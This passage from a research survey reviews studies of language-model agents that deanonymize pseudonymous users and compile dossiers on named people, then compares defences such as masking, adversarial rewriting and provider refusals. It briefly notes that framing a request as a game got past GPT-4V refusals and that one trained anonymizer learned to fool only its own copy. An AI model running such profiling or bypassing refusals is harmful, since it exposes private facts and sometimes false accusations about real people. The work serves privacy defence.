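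Deanonymization, unlike attribute inference, links a pseudonymous account to a real person or to another account of the same person. An inferred age can be nearly right if it is off by six years, but a link to the wrong person is simply wrong. Attribute inference can supply the quasi-identifiers for the search, and the system must then find the one person who fits them all or determine that it can't.

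Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can identify people from their posts without human help in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. Four of the paper's six authors are at ETH Zurich, but it isn't by the SRI Lab. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the links and other direct identifiers from summaries of the users' posts, then gave the summaries to an agent with web search. The agent correctly named 226 users, or 67%. It named the wrong person for 25 and gave no answer for nearly all the others, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

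These users had published their real names and had no reason to hide where they worked or what they had built. Lermen and colleagues say such profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, so the 67% may be too high for people in general. They expect the rate of wrong guesses to generalize better, because a well-calibrated attacker should not guess wrongly more often on harder profiles.

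If ordinary pseudonymous accounts are harder to identify, a larger share of the names the agent gives would be wrong. In the Hacker News test, it named the wrong person for about 7% of users. If it did the same with ordinary accounts but correctly identified only 10% of them, about four in ten of the names it gave would be wrong. That would make the tool less useful to a careful investigator, but it would do little to reassure the people wrongly named.

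The researchers also ran a smaller test on people whose names had actually been withheld. Anthropic had published 125 partly redacted transcripts of interviews in which scientists described how they use AI. The agent tried to identify 33 of the scientists who had talked about their past research, and it named 11. The researchers judged nine correct and found contradictions in the other two. They didn't have the scientists' real names to check against, so nine is their best estimate. A scientist who describes a published project is unusually easy to find, since the paper has the author's name on it.

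In further experiments, the system matched profiles across two collections without web search, and its success depended heavily on what people wrote about. The researchers set it to answer only when it was confident enough for 99% of its matches to be right. It linked 45.1% of the Hacker News accounts to the correct LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1% for an older method that didn't use language models. When it had to link the same people's activity across Reddit's film forums, it managed only 2.8%, and the older method found no matches. Someone who writes only about films is still fairly hard to recognize, at least for an attacker who needs almost every match to be right.

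### Dossiers on named people

A search can also run in the other direction, from a name to private facts. Lacsina reports in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* that in September 2026 the facial recognition company Clearview was testing a tool that uses a face match to look for the person's possible addresses, employers, aliases, associates and social media accounts.

*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), published on December 1, reports the most extensive test so far. This paper isn't by the SRI Lab either, and three of its four authors also worked on the deanonymization study. Their agent writes a dossier on a named person from sources that anyone can query online. These include commercial databases, some of which search past data leaks, as Antipov (2026) reports in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности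 заканчивается*.

The researchers compared the agent with three professional investigators, who charged an average of $72 an hour, on 88 questions about the family, relationships and whereabouts of seven consenting volunteers. The investigators could use their usual tools, including paid databases and AI. Antipov reports that they answered 55% of the questions correctly in about four hours, at an average cost of $284 per investigation. The agent reached the same score for $16, about an eighteenth of the cost. With an average budget of $70, it reached 78%, and it answered 15 questions that none of the investigators had answered correctly.

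This is a much harder human benchmark than the two paper authors who labelled PersonalReddit. But there were only seven targets, and answers about the same person tend to be right or wrong together, so the 88 questions provide less evidence than 88 independent ones would. The investigators also had to work entirely online, whereas they can normally interview witnesses or visit places. The cost comparison is therefore fair for online research, but not for everything a client might hire an investigator to do.

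In a second test, the agent wrote dossiers on about 140 volunteers, and 89 of them read theirs in full and rated it. The dossiers averaged 12,800 words and cost about $100 each. The volunteers, who were well placed to judge whether the facts were true, gave them an average of 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy. About 80% found at least one fact they considered extremely hard to discover, and 27% rated the potential harm from disclosure as high. Their median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to produce something comparable, but this is a guess, since most people have little idea how long an investigation takes.

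Some of the agent's findings were the kind of inference the SRI Lab had studied, but the agent had more material to draw on. It sometimes worked out a person's time zone from the timestamps on their software changes. It also reconstructed the dates of two of one volunteer's relationships and noticed that they overlapped, which exposed an affair he thought he had hidden well. Another volunteer was certain that his home address had never appeared online and assumed that the agent had deduced it. This account comes from *AI 已经能「开盒」所有人* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿.

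Nearly 97% of the volunteers found at least one error, which is compatible with the high accuracy ratings because each dossier contains so many statements. When the researchers checked 20 dossiers in detail, about 3% of the statements were false and another 2% could not be confirmed or refuted. One dossier listed the family cat, which had its own Facebook page, as the volunteer's sister. Another wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating his achievements, an error he said could end a career. According to 爱范儿, 13% of the false statements that were assessed could have caused serious harm. Readers have little reason to doubt such statements when they know that most of the dossier is accurate.

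In a test described by 爱范儿, the researchers also tried to mislead the agent with false information about a single volunteer. They thanked an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements, changed the birth year and home town on social media profiles, and altered the dates of an internship on LinkedIn. The agent compared these details with other sources and wrote in its dossier that the volunteer seemed to be engaging in deliberate, mild obfuscation. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, raising the cost of the investigation by 5%. These were a few small changes to a long and otherwise truthful record. Someone who had used false details consistently from the start would leave the agent much less to check them against.

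## Defences: masking, rewriting and refusal

One way to prevent attribute inference is to remove the clues before anyone else reads the text. The standard commercial method is entity masking, in which a program detects and blanks out names, places, dates and similar items.

### Masking names, places and dates

In their 2023 study, Staab and colleagues ran the PersonalReddit comments through an entity-masking tool from Microsoft Azure. They set it to remove places, organizations, events, dates, ages, numbers, sums of money, and references to people, including words such as "husband". The tool removed any item it detected with at least 40% confidence, a low threshold. The researchers then asked GPT-4 to infer the five attributes that the tool's categories covered: location, age, occupation, place of birth and income.

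GPT-4's accuracy on location fell only from about 86% to 55%, even though the tool had blanked out every place name it found. Masking helped most at hardness 1, where the text states the attribute outright, and accuracy fell by 41.1 points, from 85.0% to 43.9%. The drop was 19 points at hardness 2, about 14 at hardness 3 and only 7.7 at hardness 5. Hardness 5 had just 13 labels, and the figures are consistent with 9 correct answers before masking and 8 after, so the drop there may come from a single label. Hardness 4 was an exception, with a drop of 31.6 points, because many of its labels depend on names that the tool removes, such as the name of a local event.

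Masking tools remove names, places and dates, so they tend to leave in other clues, such as a mention of a hook turn.

### Rewriting against a simulated attacker

A model that recognizes a mention of a hook turn as a clue can also help remove it. *Language Models Are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) introduced adversarial anonymization, in which one model infers attributes from a text and another rewrites the text to remove the clues. The two steps repeat over several rounds.

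The user starts with a text $t_0$ and a set of attributes $\mathcal{A}$ to hide. In round $i$, the inference model reads the current text $t_i$ and produces a set of guesses with its reasoning:

$$A_i = \{a_i \in M_{\text{inf}}(t_i) \mid a \in \mathcal{A}\}$$

The rewriting model receives the text and the guesses, and returns a new version:

$$t_{i+1} = M_{\text{anon}}(t_i, A_i)$$

If the inference model outputs "Melbourne, because of the hook turn", the rewriting model might change the phrase to "waiting to turn". The loop stops when the inference model can no longer infer any of the attributes, or after a fixed number of rounds. Both models receive only the current version, so the inference model works from the same text a stranger would see. In an example adapted from a real comment, the first round removed direct references to the author's sex. The inference model then used subtler wording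 to infer it, but after another rewrite it could no longer do so with any certainty.

Older tests of anonymization count how many of the revealing passages a tool masks. Staab and colleagues show why this misleads with a comment that begins "I was 9 when the first iPhone was released" and continues "Now I am 25". A tool that masks only one of these passages scores about 50% but doesn't protect the writer's age, because the remaining passage either states it or lets anyone who knows that the iPhone came out in 2007 work out roughly when the writer was born. The researchers therefore count an attribute as protected only when a strong model can't infer it from the whole text.

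The researchers evaluated 13 models on the 426 PersonalReddit profiles with at most 1,000 tokens, using GPT-4 as the final attacker. The attacker's accuracy was 86.7% on unmodified text and 66.3% on text masked by the Azure tool. When GPT-4 also did the rewriting, accuracy was 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. The paper presents the three-round result as a drop from the 66.3% for masked text. Compared with unmodified text, masking lowered accuracy by about 20 points and three rounds of rewriting lowered it by about 41.

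GPT-4 protected the profiles better in two rounds of rewriting with the simulated attacker's guesses than in five rounds without them.

The researchers measured utility, or how well a text keeps its meaning and readability, by combining GPT-4's ratings of both with a measure of word overlap with the original. The Azure masking tool scored 0.76 out of 1. GPT-4's rewriting scored higher even after five rounds, although word overlap favours masking, which leaves most of the text unchanged. The gap was much wider in a study where 50 participants rated 200 anonymized versions of synthetic texts. Readability averaged 0.89 for rewriting and 0.38 for masking, and preserved meaning averaged 0.73 and 0.47. For 93% of the rewritten texts, most raters would have used the anonymized version in an online conversation, compared with 37% of the masked texts.

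### What rewriting leaves behind

After five rounds of rewriting, the attacker was still right about 40% of the time. Some of this is guesswork that no rewriting can prevent. Guessing sex at random would alone add about 13 percentage points to the average accuracy. In one example the researchers describe, the rewriting model had removed every mention of the author's sex from comments about lipstick, but the attacker still correctly guessed from the topic that the author was a woman.

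Rewriting protected location better than the average alone would show. After three rounds, GPT-4 still got 46.1% of country-level labels right but only 1.3% of city-level ones, compared with 24.6% after masking. Rewriting therefore removed the more dangerous information, since a city narrows the search for a person far more than a country does.

These figures depend on the attacker. Weaker models such as GPT-3.5 made the rewritten text look safer than it was. Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3 Opus agreed closely with GPT-4 for four rounds, but in the fifth, GPT-4 overestimated the protection from its own rewriting by about four points. All these attackers date from 2024 or earlier, and none could search the web. *AgentDoxx* (2026), a test of 15 model configurations, found that standard anonymization leaves a substantial risk of re-identification by agents that can search. Li and Li (2026) designed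 a rewriting method for this threat in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* and tested it on interview transcripts. Each of three search agents re-identified fewer people with this method than with any other tested method that did not use differential privacy, which protects text by adding random noise.

Adversarial anonymization worked best with GPT-4, but using GPT-4 means sending the private text to an outside company. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, came close to GPT-4 but is too large for most personal computers. Each round of rewriting also loses some of the text's meaning. In the human study, the score for preserved meaning fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three.

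### Smaller models and gentler edits

Small models can run on a user's own machine, but they tend to edit too much. In *Look Twice before You Leap*, Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3 8B for both roles and found that it reduced expressive comments to vague summaries, because it kept reacting to clues that were imagined or revealed almost nothing. Their method, RLAA, adds a step in which the model checks whether the text supports each guess. Only guesses that pass this check lead to rewriting, and the loop stops when none are left. On the 525 synthetic examples from the 2023 study, this doubled the rating for preserved meaning from 3.5 to 7.1 out of 10, while the attacker's accuracy rose by less than two points. The check also missed some leaks that human annotators judged genuine, about 5% with Llama 3 8B and 14% with Qwen2.5 7B.

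Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) instead trained a small model for the task by trial and error in *GRASP*. The model earns a reward when a fixed copy of itself can no longer make confident guesses and the text keeps enough of its meaning. When the researchers penalized only correct guesses, the model learned to disguise clues just well enough to fool the copy, but not a stronger attacker. At GRASP's most private setting, the attacker's accuracy on SynthPAI comments fell from 62.0% to 19.5%, but preserved meaning scored only 0.42 out of 1. On a harder set of comments, accuracy fell from 78.1% to 33.2%. The Azure tool lowered accuracy on SynthPAI by only one percentage point, probably because the simulated users avoided stating their attributes, which left little to mask.

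Someone asking for advice about a divorce has to mention the marriage but doesn't have to reveal the city. IntentAnony, which Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, infers the writer's purpose, limits how much the text may reveal about each attribute, and removes the clues that the purpose doesn't require. On SynthPAI, it preserved more of the text than adversarial anonymization, but the attacker was right 41.0% of the time, compared with 33.4% for adversarial anonymization. On another set of Reddit-style texts, IntentAnony both preserved more of the text and protected privacy slightly better, with the attacker right 35.3% of the time compared with 36.5%.

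TRACE-RPS, which Yan and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, combines rewriting with an attempt to make the attacker's model refuse to answer. The rewriting part, TRACE, extends adversarial anonymization by also identifying the individual words that most influence a model's inference. RPS leaves the user's words unchanged and adds a short text intended to trigger a refusal. On the 525 synthetic examples, Yan and colleagues found that TRACE alone reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 57.1% to 18.5%, and that TRACE and RPS together reduced it to zero. An attacker who guessed at random after every refusal would still be right about 13% of the time.

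RPS needs access to a model's internals, so the researchers could use only TRACE for closed models such as GPT-4o. The text RPS adds also worked on some related open models it hadn't been tuned for, but an attacker who keeps getting refusals can switch to a different kind of model. Rewriting is more dependable here because it removes the clue for every reader.

The table compares these methods with adversarial anonymization, as tested in the same paper. The percentages are the attacker's accuracy, so lower is better. Utility runs from 0 to 1. The GRASP figures are for the setting that best balances privacy and utility.

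| Method | Test texts | Unprotected | Adversarial anonymization | New method | Utility, adversarial anonymization | Utility, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAA | 525 synthetic examples | 44.4% | 19.5% | 21.3% | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| GRASP | SynthPAI | 62.0% | 36.5% | 26.0% | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| IntentAnony | SynthPAI | 60.7% | 33.4% | 41.0% | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| TRACE | SynthPAI | 70.6% | 41.9% | 33.9% | – | – |

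The rows aren't comparable with one another, because the papers used different attackers, rewriting models and utility measures. Within each of the first three rows, the method with better privacy has lower utility. None of these methods guarantees privacy, and a stronger model might still find clues that the test attackers missed. They also can't help with text that is already public, since copies survive in archives such as the one used to build PersonalReddit.

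### Rewriting by hand

People could also edit their own posts, if they knew what to change. *Beyond PII* reports a 2025 survey of 240 American adults, each of whom read four short SynthPAI comments. Every comment allowed a model to infer one of the eight attributes. Participants recognized the right attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random guessing. They did best on location and relationship status, at over 60%, and worst on occupation, at 21%.

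The researchers then told the participants which attribute a model could infer and asked them to rewrite the comment to hide it. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. ChatGPT, given the same information and a simple prompt, succeeded 50% of the time. Rescriber, a tool that removes personal information from messages to chatbots, succeeded 24% of the time at best, excluding the comments in which it found nothing to remove.

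Most failures came from changing the wrong words. One comment began "MBA felt right" and later said that doors had opened "career-wise & personally". A participant who replaced "MBA" with "getting my degree" hid the writer's education. Another deleted "career-wise" but left "MBA". ChatGPT made similar mistakes. In a comment about a ghost in Munich's Residenz, it replaced the palace's name with "a famous palace" but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls, and the model still inferred Munich. A participant hid the city by writing instead about a "local ghost story spot" and an executed man.

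The researchers sorted 124 of the rewrites by strategy. Paraphrasing was the most common and the least effective, working in 37% of cases. Deleting the clue worked in 63%, replacing it with something more general in 67%, and making it ambiguous in 71%. The sample deliberately included about as many successes as failures, so these rates are too high for rewrites in general. The rate for ambiguity is also based on only 14 examples. Even so, the low rate for paraphrasing fits the pattern of rewrites that keep the clue in different words. Adding false or irrelevant details worked in 58% of cases, but the attacker saw only one comment, and the decoy test with planted details suggested that an agent that can compare sources is harder to mislead.

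Participants had less at stake than they would have with their own posts, and 28% weren't concerned about any of the four inferences. But unlike someone writing an ordinary comment, they knew that the survey was about privacy and which attribute to hide.

### Refusal by the provider

The companies that run the models could train them to refuse requests to profile people, but in 2023 they had barely begun. Staab and colleagues found that the models from OpenAI and Meta refused none of the profiling requests, while Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's 10.7%. Google's figure probably overstates its protection, because many of the refusals involved comments about sensitive subjects such as domestic violence, which may have triggered a different safety filter. The researchers say that sharing their data with the four companies before publication led to an active discussion.

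A profiling request is hard to recognize because it contains only everyday comments and a question about who might have written them, with no dangerous instructions. A stalker could send it, but so could a historian with a bundle of unsigned letters or someone who wants to know what their own posts reveal. Adversarial anonymization begins by asking a model to infer the author's attributes, so a model that refused all such requests would also refuse to help people protect themselves. Presenting the task as a game can also get around refusals, as it did with GPT-4V when it was given photographs.

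More recent results suggest that refusals remained too rare to stop the attack. In tests by Yan and colleagues, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly inferred about 70% of the attributes in the synthetic examples, so they must have refused less than a third of the requests. Stricter training could make refusals more common, but an attacker could still switch to an open model.
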